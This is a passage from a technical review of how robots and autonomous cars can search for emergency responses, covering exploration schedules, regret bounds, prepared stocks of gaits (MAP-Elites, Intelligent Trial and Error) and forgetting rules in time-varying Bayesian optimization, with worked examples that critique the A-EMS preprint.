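At step 0 all the actions have the same score, so the bonus can affect only the four choices after that. Even the highest weight, 0.26, is too low to change the choice in the three-action example, where the car brakes unless the weight is at least 0.67. The schedule also ends early for a search that smooths its measurements, because by step 5 the car has barely begun to show the effect of its first actions.

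How much the bonus matters depends on the size of the error-rates, and the preprint mentions no rescaling. At one test location, normal errors were around 26 and the alarm limit was 35. Even if the error took all 30 steps to rise from 26 to 35, it would rise by 0.3 per step, over ten times the largest bonus. So if the error-rates went into the model unscaled, the bonus would decide only between actions with nearly equal predictions.

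The search would still explore, but for another reason. Suppose the car's first action is to coast and the error rises by 1.2. With the reported settings, and leaving aside the discount for older results, the model now predicts 0.6 for coasting, with an uncertainty of 0.07. For a very different action, such as hard braking, it still predicts zero, with an uncertainty of 0.1. The scores at step 1 are

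coasting: 0.6 − 0.26 × 0.07 = 0.58

hard braking: 0 − 0.26 × 0.1 = −0.026

The car tries a very different action, but it would do so even if β were zero. The starting prediction is zero, so untried actions look better than any that let the error rise. If the next action instead lowers the error by 0.3, the model predicts about −0.15 for it, and the car stays with it because no untried action can score below −0.026.

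On these assumptions, the car switches from exploration to exploitation when it finds an action that lowers the error, largely regardless of the schedule. If it found no such action, it could go on trying new ones well after step 5, when β is zero. That may be sensible if everything so far has failed, but it defeats the schedule's purpose of ensuring timely convergence. The problem would be worst for hard braking in front of an obstacle, which usually only slows the rise in error, so an untried action could look better than the one that is saving the car.

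If the researchers did rescale the error-rates to a few hundredths, the bonus could matter a lot. The preprint's experiments don't show whether it did, because none of them tests the schedule separately. Researchers could find out whether the schedule helps by repeating the same search with β at zero throughout, and again with a constant positive β. Maguire and colleagues say that they chose the function only to demonstrate the method, and that engineers could tune it or let the agent learn it.

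A schedule may not be worth the trouble. *Portfolio Allocation for Bayesian Optimization* (2010) reports that Lizotte tried one for the minimum improvement used in the probability rule, and that it did no better than a constant on a set of test functions. But those tests did not involve emergencies, and the case for a schedule is stronger when time is about to run out.

### Why regret guarantees say little about 30 steps

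Confidence bounds are popular partly because they come with proofs. For GP-UCB, the standard version for Gaussian processes, *Portfolio Allocation for Bayesian Optimization* gives a limit on the total regret after T steps. With high probability, it is at most of order

√(T · β_T · γ_T)

Here β_T is the exploration parameter and γ_T is the *maximum information gain*, the most that T observations can reveal about the unknown function. For a fixed function, *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Non-Constant Evaluation Time* (Imamura, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2020) gives it as the largest value of ½ log det(I + K/σ²) over all choices of T actions. K holds the kernel values between those actions, I is the identity matrix and σ² is here the noise variance.

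If β_T · γ_T grows more slowly than T, the regret per step shrinks towards zero over a long run. But "of order" leaves out a constant factor. Limits of 2√T and 2,000√T are of the same order, but after 30 steps the first is about 11 and the second is about 11,000.

Sentenac and colleagues state the constants for a simpler problem, with K separate actions and no kernel. With no earlier data, the optimistic rule's regret is at most

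Σ ( 2 log(K/δ) / Δ_i + Δ_i )

with probability at least 1 − 2T²δ. The sum runs over the inferior actions, and Δ_i is the reward that action i loses per step compared with the best one. Take three actions, two of which lose 0.3 per step. For 30 steps and a probability of 95%, the formula limits the regret to about 155. A car that chose a bad action every single time would lose only 30 × 0.3 = 9. The guarantee is true but says nothing about the car, and it would take about 800 steps, or 40 seconds, before it ruled anything out.

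These limits are for the worst case. A search can do much better when similar actions have similar results, so the rule may still perform well in 30 steps. Tests have to establish whether it does, because the proof doesn't show this.

A-EMS also departs from the conditions of such proofs, which require the optimistic bound to be at least as optimistic as the true value at every step. Sentenac and colleagues achieve this for runs of unknown length by slowly increasing the multiplier on the uncertainty, whereas A-EMS reduces that multiplier to zero. The standard proofs also assume that an action's average result stays the same over time. Imamura and colleagues study functions that change, and compare each choice with the best one available at that moment. This comparison is more relevant for a car closing in on an obstacle, because an action that was best a second ago may now cause a crash.

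### Planning for the remaining tries

Yu and colleagues call the usual acquisition functions *myopic* because they score the next try without accounting for the ones after it. A rule that looks ahead would account for what the agent might learn from the try, what it would do next in each case, and how much the whole sequence would gain. They write that such planning may help when only a very small number of tries are possible. But it requires a lot of computation and is often intractable even for two steps, and a precise plan based on a rough model may not be worth that computation.

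Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compared one-step and two-step rules on the Ackley function, a standard test with many misleading local optima. Each run had 100 tries. The figures show the best value found, averaged over ten runs, and higher is better.

| Rule | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement, one step (logarithmic form) | −16.56 | −19.29 |
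| Expected improvement, two steps | −16.87 | −19.69 |
| Knowledge gradient, one step | −5.58 | −5.74 |
| Knowledge gradient, two steps | −5.19 | −7.61 |

The second step of planning did not clearly improve results, and it made the knowledge gradient perform worse in ten dimensions. The choice between expected improvement and the knowledge gradient mattered far more. But 100 tries is over three times what A-EMS has, and only the best try counted, so bad tries carried no penalty.

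Planning ahead did help with much smaller budgets in *BRiG-AFA* (2026), where the task is to classify something by choosing a few of its features to measure, one at a time. With only one measurement, the far-sighted and myopic rules necessarily make the same choice. In a test designed to reward foresight, the far-sighted rule raised accuracy from 64% to 69% with two measurements and from 69% to 73% with three. With five and eight measurements, the gains fell to 1.9 and 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

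On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the method that looks ahead reached 50% accuracy after four pixels, compared with 40% for the myopic rule. Averaged over budgets from 2 to 16 pixels, the myopic rule scored 52.6% and choosing pixels at random scored 52.4%, so a myopic rule can be hardly better than chance when the budget is tight. Looking ahead helped most when there was time to act on the first measurements but not enough to measure everything.

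A car's search differs in that each action also moves the car, and a wrong one can end the search. The far-sighted rule in *BRiG-AFA* also learned its strategy from many training examples, which nobody has for an unforeseen emergency. A simpler option is to make the number of tries left an input to the score. *HiFo-Prompt* (2025), which uses language models to design search rules, describes an acquisition function that does this. A car could similarly estimate the time to collision and stop exploring earlier when that time is shorter. A-EMS, by contrast, stops awarding bonuses at step 5 whether the obstacle is 4 metres away or 12.

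## Does a stock of responses prepared in advance help?

A-EMS starts each search with the same prediction for every action, so its first action may be one that a simulator could have ruled out beforehand. A fixed fallback, by contrast, stays the same even when it doesn't work. A middle course is to compute thousands of varied responses before deployment and let the agent search among them when something goes wrong. A well-known method of this kind, for damaged robots, is Intelligent Trial and Error. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), published in *Nature* in 2015, describes the method, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret helped to develop before he co-authored A-EMS.

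### Filling a map with gaits

Their main robot has six legs and 18 motors. A gait is a list of 36 numbers that set how far and when each leg moves. Each number can take 21 values, which gives about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible gaits, far too many to search on a broken robot.

Cully and colleagues therefore sort gaits by a simpler description, the share of time that each leg spends on the ground. They round each share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait. An algorithm called *MAP-Elites* then looks for the fastest gait of each type, using a simulation of the undamaged robot:

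1. It simulates 400 random gaits for five seconds each and stores them by type, along with the distance covered.
2. It picks a stored gait at random, copies it, and gives each of the 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing.
3. It simulates the altered gait to find its type and speed.
4. It stores the altered gait if that type is still empty or if the new gait is faster than the stored one. Otherwise, it discards it.
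5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has run 40 million simulations.

An altered copy often belongs to a different type from the original, so a good gait of one type can lead to a good gait of another. After 20 million simulations, MAP-Elites had found gaits for about 13,000 types, with an average speed of 0.22 metres per second. The same number of random gaits covered only 8,600 types, with an average speed of 0.06 metres per second. Making a full map took two weeks on a 16-core computer, but engineers need to do it only once for each robot design.

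A search for the single fastest gait would discard a gait that hardly uses the left middle leg, because an intact robot can walk faster with all six. MAP-Elites keeps that gait because it is the best of its type. If the robot later loses that leg, it already has a gait that may still work, although nobody planned for the loss.

### Correcting the map by trial

When the robot's performance drops by a set amount, it starts to test gaits from the map. A Gaussian process predicts the speed of each one, and its prior mean is the speed from the simulation. After one trial of gait x₁ with measured speed y₁, the prediction for any gait x is

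prediction(x) = map(x) + k(x, x₁) · (y₁ − map(x₁)) / (k(x₁, x₁) + noise)

If map(x) were zero everywhere, this formula would give the mean used in a search without a map. With the map, the model has to learn only how the damaged robot differs from the simulated one. A trial that goes worse than predicted also lowers the predictions for similar gaits. With the kernel that Cully and colleagues chose, one trial shifts the predictions for about 10% of the stored gaits by more than a quarter as much as it shifts the prediction for the tested gait.

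The robot picks each gait by an upper confidence bound with a low weight on uncertainty, 0.05, because most of the exploring was already done in simulation. It stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed that the model predicts for any gait in the map. This predicted maximum tends to drop as promising gaits fail, so the robot gradually accepts slower gaits. It also stops after 20 trials, which happened in 2 of 240 runs on the real robot.

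Suppose the map holds six gaits and the robot has lost a leg that gaits A and B both rely on. The kernel is 1 for a gait with itself, 0.8 between A and B, and 0 for every other pair. There is no noise, and the robot always tries the gait with the highest predicted speed. Speeds are in metres per second.

| Gait | Prediction from the map | Prediction after trying A | Real speed after the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
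| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| F | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The robot tries A and walks 0.35 slower than predicted. This lowers the prediction for B to 0.38 − 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.10, so the robot skips B and tries C. C reaches 0.28, and the search ends after two trials because no other prediction is higher.

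With a flat prior, every gait would start at the average of 0.24. The robot would have no reason to try C before D, E or F, so it would need 3.2 trials on average to find C, and sometimes five. If the map held another 30 slow gaits unlike any of these, the informed search would still take two trials, while the flat search, still starting from 0.24, would take about 18.

The map can also cause the robot to miss a fast gait. Suppose that C fails too, at 0.05, and that the only fast gait on the damaged robot is F, at 0.28. The robot tries A, C and then D, which reaches 0.15. No remaining prediction is higher than that, so the robot stops without trying F, which a flat search would have found.

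The method therefore depends on the assumption that behaviours that don't use the damaged parts have similar results before and after the damage. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) calls this the transferability hypothesis. The hypothesis is more plausible for a robot with six legs than for one with two.

### How fast the robot recovered

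Cully and colleagues tested the real robot in six conditions and compared the gaits it found with a standard hand-designed one. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
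| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. With two legs missing, the robot walked at 70% of the speed of an intact robot using the standard gait.

To find out which part of the method mattered, they removed parts of it in simulation and measured the best speed after 17 trials.

| Method | Speed after 17 trials |
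|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 |
| Random choice from the map | 0.21 |
| Gaussian process search of the map, flat prior | 0.20 |
| Gaussian process search of all 36 numbers, no map | 0.04 |

Most of the benefit came from having the stock, since even random choices from it led to a usable gait. The Gaussian process beat random choice only when it started from the simulated speeds. With a flat prior, it reached 0.25 after 150 trials, which is still slower than the full method after 17. A-EMS may have the same problem, since it also searches with a flat prior and has only 30 steps.

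### When the answer is not in the stock

The same researchers damaged a robotic arm in 14 ways and had it drop a ball into a bin. In 12 of these cases, the arm always got within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre. In the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the positions that would have worked were not in the map. The researchers had sorted the arm's positions only by where the gripper ended up, which left out other differences that mattered.

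A stock of responses can help even if it doesn't match the new situation exactly. In simulation, a damaged robot using a map made on flat ground found gaits faster than 0.2 metres per second on slopes of up to 10 degrees, in fewer than 15 trials. Engineers can also prepare several maps. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes a method that chooses among several simulated priors. This method did better than a hand-chosen prior that didn't suit the task.

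Another option is to simulate the damaged robot after the damage occurs. In *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025), a six-legged robot that has lost one or two legs finds a new gait in a simulation that runs faster than real time. The robot needs no stored gaits, but it must first find out what is broken so that the simulation includes the right damage.

In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a four-legged robot learn a varied stock of gaits from five hours of real practice, without a hand-built simulator. After damage, the robot searched this stock with the 2015 method. It did better than the alternatives in 3 of 5 real damage scenarios and 5 of 9 simulated ones, although the researchers ran each real test only twice. When a whole leg failed in simulation, it did worse than another method with just eight gaits,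 all nearly as good as the best. The researchers explain that many of their robot's gaits rely on the same limbs, so damage to one limb can spoil much of the stock.

### Trials that make things worse

A damaged robot may damage itself further by trying fast gaits. Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues studied this risk in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016), using a simulation of the iCub, a humanoid robot that costs about €250,000. The damaged robot had to crawl quickly while keeping the force of its impacts with the ground below a limit. With the 2015 method, it exceeded that limit in a median of about 29 out of 30 trials.

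Their version also stores the simulated contact forces in the map. It scores each gait by multiplying its expected improvement by the probability that it is safe. A gait with an expected improvement of 0.10 and a 30% chance of being safe scores 0.03, which is lower than the 0.045 scored by a gait with an expected improvement of 0.05 and a 90% chance of being safe. This greatly reduced the median number of unsafe trials, to below 10 for three kinds of damage and to 14 for the fourth, but that is still too many for a robot that one bad fall could ruin.

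Trials also move the robot, and could move it into a wall. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues replaced the search for one best gait with a planner that chooses each three-second movement based on the robot's position and its target. A real six-legged robot with a missing leg needed a median of 13 movements to reach each target, compared with 28 when it planned without learning from its trials. But the computer took up to a minute to choose each movement, and the robot received its exact position from external cameras.

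A short trial can also make a poor gait look good. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, simulated 24 gaits on damaged six-legged robots and recorded how well each kept working when repeated. After new damage, the robot runs up to ten short trials and uses pessimistic estimates to choose among the gaits. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, its final gait scored 0.106 higher than the one chosen by a search modelled on the 2015 method and 0.086 higher than the old gait.

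These differences imply that the search modelled on the 2015 method ended with slightly worse performance than not adapting at all. It had only 24 gaits to choose from, so this is weak evidence about a search of 13,000, but it does show that a search can leave a robot no better off than keeping its old gait. On a score that also counts performance during the trials, even Kim's method had no clear advantage over keeping the old gait. Kim's robot had also practised with the same three types of damage, though on different legs.

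### Policies that adapt without a search

*Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) contrasts the 2015 search with newer methods that include faults in the policy's training. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains expert policies for particular failures, such as the loss of both hind legs. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), one policy infers from recent joint readings that a motor has lost power and changes the rhythm of the robot's steps. The researchers tested it on flat ground with a real 68-kilogram robot and on uneven ground in simulation. But *FT-WBC* (2026) notes that training on a preset list of faults doesn't fully prepare a robot for faults outside the list.

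In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) tried to avoid a prepared list of responses by training one policy on a wide variety of randomly generated robots. The policy receives no description of the body it controls and has to infer it from a memory that can reach back about 18 seconds and includes earlier falls. On ten simulated robots not used in training, it covered 96% of the distance to a goal on average, and 98% after five seconds of practice. Policies trained for each robot individually covered 99%.

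When the researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, the robot switched to walking on its other three legs. They had not trained it on locked knees, but they had varied the range of motion of its joints during training, and a locked knee is an extreme case of a limited range. This similarity may explain why the policy could handle the fault.

Flying robots have less time to adapt because they can't stand still between trials. *RAPTOR* (2025) condenses 1,000 teacher policies into one that infers in flight how its quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) responds. *MAVEN* (2026) reports that a single policy kept a real quadrotor on course when researchers attached weights to it in mid-air, and kept it flying fast after a severe loss of thrust in one rotor. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), the quadrotor's policy kept training during the flight with the help of a computer on the ground,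 and compensated for an unfamiliar wind after two or three updates. A conventional approach can also work. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) combines fault diagnosis with a model of the motors, and its drone flew through unknown forests after a rotor failed.

These policies are a better model for emergencies than a search that takes a minute. But nearly all of these tests changed how the robot's own body responds to commands, a change its sensors can detect within a few steps. A vending machine in the road doesn't change how a car steers or brakes, so measuring the car's response to commands wouldn't reveal the danger.

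### What a car could take from this

A single trial on the six-legged robot took 8 seconds, and the car has 1.4 seconds before it hits the vending machine. The robot could also stand still between trials and measure its success directly as speed. The car keeps moving and may crash before it has a clear result.

Choosing a response from the stock is much faster than testing the responses. The six-legged robot's computer picked the first gait in 0.03 seconds. Engineers could simulate thousands of ways to brake and swerve, at different speeds and with obstacles in different places, and have the car carry out the one predicted to work best. The car would still be using a prepared fallback, and the choice would be only as good as the simulation. Even a crude simulation would be enough to select hard braking in the vending machine example.

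A-EMS could use such a stock as its prior mean, so that its first action would be hard braking instead of an arbitrary one. If the simulation was wrong, for example because of ice on the road, the search could still correct the predictions. With Maguire and colleagues' settings, three observations of an action would remove three quarters of the error in its prediction. The car would therefore lose only a few of its 30 steps to a wrong prior, provided it still had room to use the rest.

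## How much should recent data count against old data?

An agent that searches for a response during an emergency learns from results that soon go out of date. For example, steering left may take a car past a vending machine that is 8 metres away, but the same steering at 2 metres ends in a crash.

The error-rate also depends on distance, which makes old results look too good. An obstacle's area in the image is proportional to 1/d², where d is its distance. If the autoencoder copies every part of the obstacle equally badly, the extra error is proportional to this area. For a car coasting at a steady speed, the error-rate is then proportional to 1/d³, so halving the distance makes it eight times as high. Coasting at 8 metres therefore looks better than hard braking at 4 metres, although braking is the better action at both distances.

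*Forgetting* is any rule that gives older observations less influence than recent ones. It reduces this problem but leaves the agent with less data. Suppose an agent estimates the value of one action by averaging its last W results. Each result has a noise variance of 1, and the true value drifts at random, with a variance of 0.03 per step. The expected squared error of the estimate is

error = 1/W + 0.03 (W + 1)(2W + 1) / 6W

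| Results averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Ten results give the best estimate here. The best number would be lower if the drift were faster and higher if the measurements were noisier. A car also spreads its 30 results over many different actions, which makes estimation harder.

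### Deleting old results

The simplest rule is to start again at regular intervals. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, study this rule with a model in which the reward of each action x changes a little at every step:

f_t+1(x) = √(1 − ε) · f_t(x) + √ε · g_t+1(x)

Here g is a new random function at each step, and ε is the rate of change. If ε is 0, nothing changes, and if ε is 1, each step is independent of the one before. With *periodic resets*, the agent deletes all its data every N steps. Bogunovic and colleagues set N to 12ε^(−1/4), rounded up, in their simulations with a smooth kernel. This gives 38 steps for ε = 0.01 and 22 for ε = 0.1, so a 30-step emergency response would contain one reset or none. A reset at step 22 would leave the car eight steps to find a good action again. In the simulations, the agent tended to do worse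 just after each reset.

A *sliding window* avoids these sudden losses by always keeping the last W steps. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) gives the rule for separate actions. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

average result of a in the last W steps + bonus for uncertainty

The agent has no data on any action it hasn't tried within the window. *No-Regret Algorithms for Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (Zhou and Shroff, 2021) adapts both resets and windows to Gaussian processes.

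Guarantees for such rules often depend on a *variation budget* V, the total amount by which rewards may change during the run. *Incentivized Exploration* cites a near-optimal method with a worst-case regret of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3) after T steps. This regret per step shrinks over time if V stays fixed, but not if the situation keeps changing at a steady rate, because V then grows in proportion to T. The theory doesn't clearly favour windows over resets. *Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2024) quotes the same rate for both when rewards are a linear function of the action's features.

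Another option is to reset only when something has changed. In *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2022), a test after each observation decides whether to keep the data or start again, so nobody has to know the rate of change beforehand. A simple test of this kind would reset when

|result − prediction| > 3 × standard deviation of the prediction

This works well for a sudden change, such as a patch of ice. But when the car is in front of an obstacle, the error rate may rise so steeply that the test deletes the car's data when the car most needs them.

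The guarantees are also weaker when the agent doesn't know the amount of change, V. *An Optimization-based Algorithm for Non-stationary Kernel Bandits without Prior Knowledge* (2022) lists the limits on regret for one resetting method. Apart from factors for the number of dimensions, the limit is of order T^(2/3) V^(1/3) + √T if the agent knows V. If it doesn't, the second term rises to T^(3/4).

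### Letting old results fade

In Bogunovic and colleagues' model, the correlation between an action's reward now and its reward some steps ago is

c = (1 − ε)^(age/2)

With *smooth decay*, the agent multiplies the kernel by this factor. After a single result y₁ for action x₁, its prediction for any action x becomes

mean = c · k(x, x₁) · y₁ / (k(x₁, x₁) + noise)

variance = k(x, x) − c² · k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + noise)

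As the result ages, c falls towards zero, and the mean and variance return to their starting values (zero for the mean).

Bogunovic and colleagues compared these rules on temperature readings from 46 sensors at a research lab. Every ten minutes, the agent tried to pick the warmest sensor. The search without forgetting did well for a short time, but by the end of two days was barely better than choosing at random. Smooth decay did better than resets. They also used traffic sensors on a Californian motorway, where each run had only 84 readings. On a few of the test days, the search without forgetting did about as well as smooth decay, mostly because the best sensors had hardly changed. So a short run reduces the harm from old data, though a car's surroundings may change a lot in 30 steps during an emergency.

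Smooth decay also has better guarantees. The table gives the limits on average regret per step for long runs with a smooth kernel, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The 2026 result is from Mandl and Kekkonen's *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*.

| Rule | Order of the limit | Value for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic resets (2016) | ε^(1/8) | 0.56 |
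| Smooth decay (2016) | ε^(1/6) | 0.46 |
| Smooth decay (2026) | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| Lower limit for any algorithm (2016) | ε | 0.01 |

The wide gap between the last two rows means either much better algorithms exist or the proofs are still loose. Like the limits for unchanging functions, these figures leave out constants, so they can't be used to predict what happens in 30 steps.

The agent can also leave its model of the actions unchanged and give each result a weight that falls with age. *Weighted Gaussian Process Bandits for Non-stationary Environments* (2021) proved the first regret bound for this approach with Gaussian processes. The weight is often γ^age, with γ slightly below 1. *ParetoBandit* (2026), a system that distributes requests among language models, uses such weights and gives their half-life as about ln 2 / (1 − γ), or 69 steps for γ = 0.99.

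In a Gaussian process, giving a result the weight w has the same effect as dividing its noise variance by w. With γ = 0.9, a result from ten steps ago has a weight of 0.35, which almost triples its noise variance. But if measurements have almost no noise, the tripled variance is still close to zero, and a lone old result keeps nearly its full influence. Weighting therefore works poorly when results are precise but out of date.

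Smooth decay has a different weakness, which is that it assumes that things tend to return to normal. Brunzema, von Rohr and Trimpe (2022), in *On Controller Tuning with Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, point out that wear and tear doesn't work like this, since a worn bearing stays worn. Their alternative, *uncertainty injection*, leaves the predicted mean where it was and adds a fixed amount v to the variance at every step:

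mean = last estimate

variance = last variance + v · age

In a simulated test, a pendulum balanced on a moving cart while the friction in its bearing rose and stayed high. The search had to retune the controller's settings over 300 steps, and the table gives averages over 25 runs.

| Rule | Settings to tune | Regret | Unstable controllers per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth decay | 2 | 266 | 11.7 |
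| Uncertainty injection | 2 | 86 | 2.0 |
| Smooth decay | 4 | 802 | 17.8 |
| Uncertainty injection | 4 | 242 | 4.3 |

With smooth decay, the search kept going back to settings at the edge of the allowed range, many of which made the pendulum fall. Uncertainty injection greatly reduced this. But with four settings, both searches did worse than leaving the controller alone, which gave a regret of only 164.

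### Removing data by relevance

A result's age can be a poor measure of how useful it is. Suppose the car swerves once, at step 3, and then brakes 20 times. An agent with a 20-step window loses its only result about swerving and keeps 20 nearly identical ones about braking.

Bardou, Thiran and Ranieri (2024), in *This Too Shall Pass*, instead measure how much the predictions would change without a given result. For one action at one moment, the change is

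distance = √((μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)²)

where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation with the result, and μ′ and σ′ are the same without it. They combine these distances over all actions and all future times into a total, W, and compute

relevance = W(all data, all data but this result) / W(all data, no data)

A relevance of 0.01 means that deleting the result changes the predictions 1% as much as deleting all the results would. The W-DBO algorithm removes results with low relevance. A follow-up, *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization Without a Metronome* (2025), also calculates a recommended maximum number of results to keep.

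These deletions are mainly meant to speed up the algorithm. The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results, and a slow algorithm makes fewer observations of a changing world. A car with only 30 results would save little time by deleting some.

Later tests were less favourable to deletion. *BOBA* (Kelly, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) compared W-DBO with a standard confidence-bound search that deletes nothing. Both methods were run on eight changing test functions, once with 120 tries per run and once with ten minutes per run. The search without deletion had the lower average regret in 15 of the 16 comparisons, though some of the differences were small. Kelly and colleagues suggest that this search used their graphics processor better, which let it make about four observations in the time W-DBO needed for one. Speed can't explain the results with 120 tries,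 where both methods had the same number of observations and the search without deletion still did better on seven of the eight functions.

The search without deletion still gave old results less influence than recent ones, because its kernel took time as an extra input. These tests are therefore evidence against deleting old data, but not against gradually reducing their influence.

### The age penalty in A-EMS

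Maguire and colleagues alter the results themselves. Before fitting the Gaussian process, they pass each error-rate through a penalty that depends on its age in time-steps:

penalty = 6.15 ln(age) + 0.1

The penalty is 0.1 at age 1, 4.4 at age 2 and 14.3 at age 10. The preprint doesn't specify how the penalty combines with the error-rate. Adding the two is the most plausible reading, because it makes every result look worse as it ages. If the penalty replaced the error-rate, the car would lose everything it had learned. If it multiplied the error-rate, an old success of −2 would become −28.5 at age 10 and look better than when it was new.

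The next table compares this reading with the other rules, using an illustrative calculation that does not come from the preprint. In this example, the car tried an action ten steps ago that lowered the error by 2, and it hasn't tried that action since. The starting prediction has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise is negligible.

| Rule | Predicted error-rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
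| No forgetting | −2 | 0 |
| A-EMS penalty, added | +12.3 | 0 |
| Smooth decay, ε = 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.65 |
| Uncertainty injection, v = 0.1 | −2 | 1 |
| Window of 5 steps | 0 | 1 |

Smooth decay fits the car's evidence better than the penalty does. It treats an old success as a probable success, but with less certainty, whereas the penalty treats it as a certain failure.

A penalty in this direction has some justification, since old error-rates are too low when the car is approaching an obstacle. But this one seems far too large. If the car coasts for ten steps from 8 metres away, the 1/d³ rule multiplies its error-rate by 3.6. An old error-rate of 0.3 should then become about 1.1, a correction of 0.8 rather than 14.

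The penalty also counts against an action the car keeps repeating. Suppose an action lowers the error by 0.3 on each of two successive steps. After the penalty, the newer result is −0.2 and the older one is +4.1. With Maguire and colleagues' noise and starting variance, the model predicts +1.3 for that action, which is the sum of the two results divided by three. The prediction for an untried action is still about zero, so the car abandons the repeated action even though it lowered the error both times.

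This changes if the software first subtracts the average from all the results, a common step in fitting such models. The most recent results then lie below the average because they have the smallest penalties, so the car would tend to repeat its latest action whether or not it was helping. The preprint leaves out this detail, which could determine whether the car switches actions constantly or hardly at all. Running the same tests without the penalty would show whether it helps, but Maguire and colleagues don't report doing so.

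### How forgetting affects the next choice

An acquisition function responds differently to a bad prediction and an uncertain one, so the forgetting rule partly determines what the agent tries next.

Suppose braking has a known cost of 0.5, and the car once swerved right and nearly hit a lorry, at a cost of 5. The car uses smooth decay with ε = 0.1, the same starting variance of 1 and negligible noise. An optimistic agent scores each action by its mean cost minus one standard deviation, and a cautious agent by its mean cost plus one standard deviation. Both choose the action with the lowest score.

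| Steps since the swerve | Mean | Standard deviation | Optimistic score | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 24 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 2.4 |

After 24 steps, or 1.2 seconds, the optimistic agent prefers swerving right to braking. It has no new evidence that the lorry is gone. The cautious agent never swerves again, because its score for swerving can't fall below 1. But it forgets successes in the same way. If the swerve had scored −2 instead of 5, the cautious agent would go back to braking after 28 steps without a new test of the swerve. (In TVSafeOpt, a version of SafeOpt for changing conditions, this effect shrinks the set of actions that the agent may try.)

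With smooth decay, uncertainty can never exceed its starting value, but in *ParetoBandit* it has no natural limit. Without a cap, the bonus for an option left unused for a long time would eventually grow so large that the system would have to choose that option, whatever it cost. *ParetoBandit* therefore caps the bonus and chooses the forgetting rate together with the exploration weight.

Mandl and Kekkonen studied how the exploration weight β should depend on the rate of change ε. They simulated 10,000 steps of a confidence-bound search with smooth decay and found that the constant β with the lowest regret was about 2.1 for ε = 0.1, 4.3 for ε = 0.01 and 6.4 for ε = 0.001. Exploration is worth more when things change slowly because the agent can use what it learns for longer. This suggests a low β for a fast-changing emergency, although the exact values may not apply to a search of 30 steps.

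*Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that rules comparing each action with the best result so far are insufficient when the objective changes. Suppose the car's lowest error-rate was −2, at 8 metres, and every action now has a predicted error-rate of about 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Expected improvement is then practically zero for every action, so it gives the car almost no guidance. It is better to compare each action with the lowest error-rate the model predicts for the present.

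BOBA itself is an acquisition function for changing objectives. For each action, with s as the noise variance, it computes

score = −β · ½ ln(1 + σ²/s) + ln(√s / σ) + (σ² + (μ − target)²) / 2s − ½

and picks the action with the lowest score. The term with β rewards the agent for learning something, and the rest penalises predictions that are uncertain or far from a target result. Forgetting can therefore push the choice either way. Take two actions whose predicted means both equal the target, with s = 0.01. A fresh one with a variance of 0.01 scores −0.3 at β = 1, while an old one with a variance of 0.65 scores 28, so BOBA avoids the old one. At β = 32, the highest value that Kelly and colleagues tried for this version, the scores are −11 and −37, and it picks the old one.

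One of the BOBA variants had the lowest average regret on six of the eight test functions when given 120 tries, and on four of the eight when given ten minutes. But Kelly and colleagues report the best β for each function and set the target from the function's known optimum, and an agent in an unforeseen situation wouldn't know the best β or the optimum.

### Choosing how fast to forget

With smooth decay, the correlation falls to one half after

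2 ln 2 / −ln(1 − ε)

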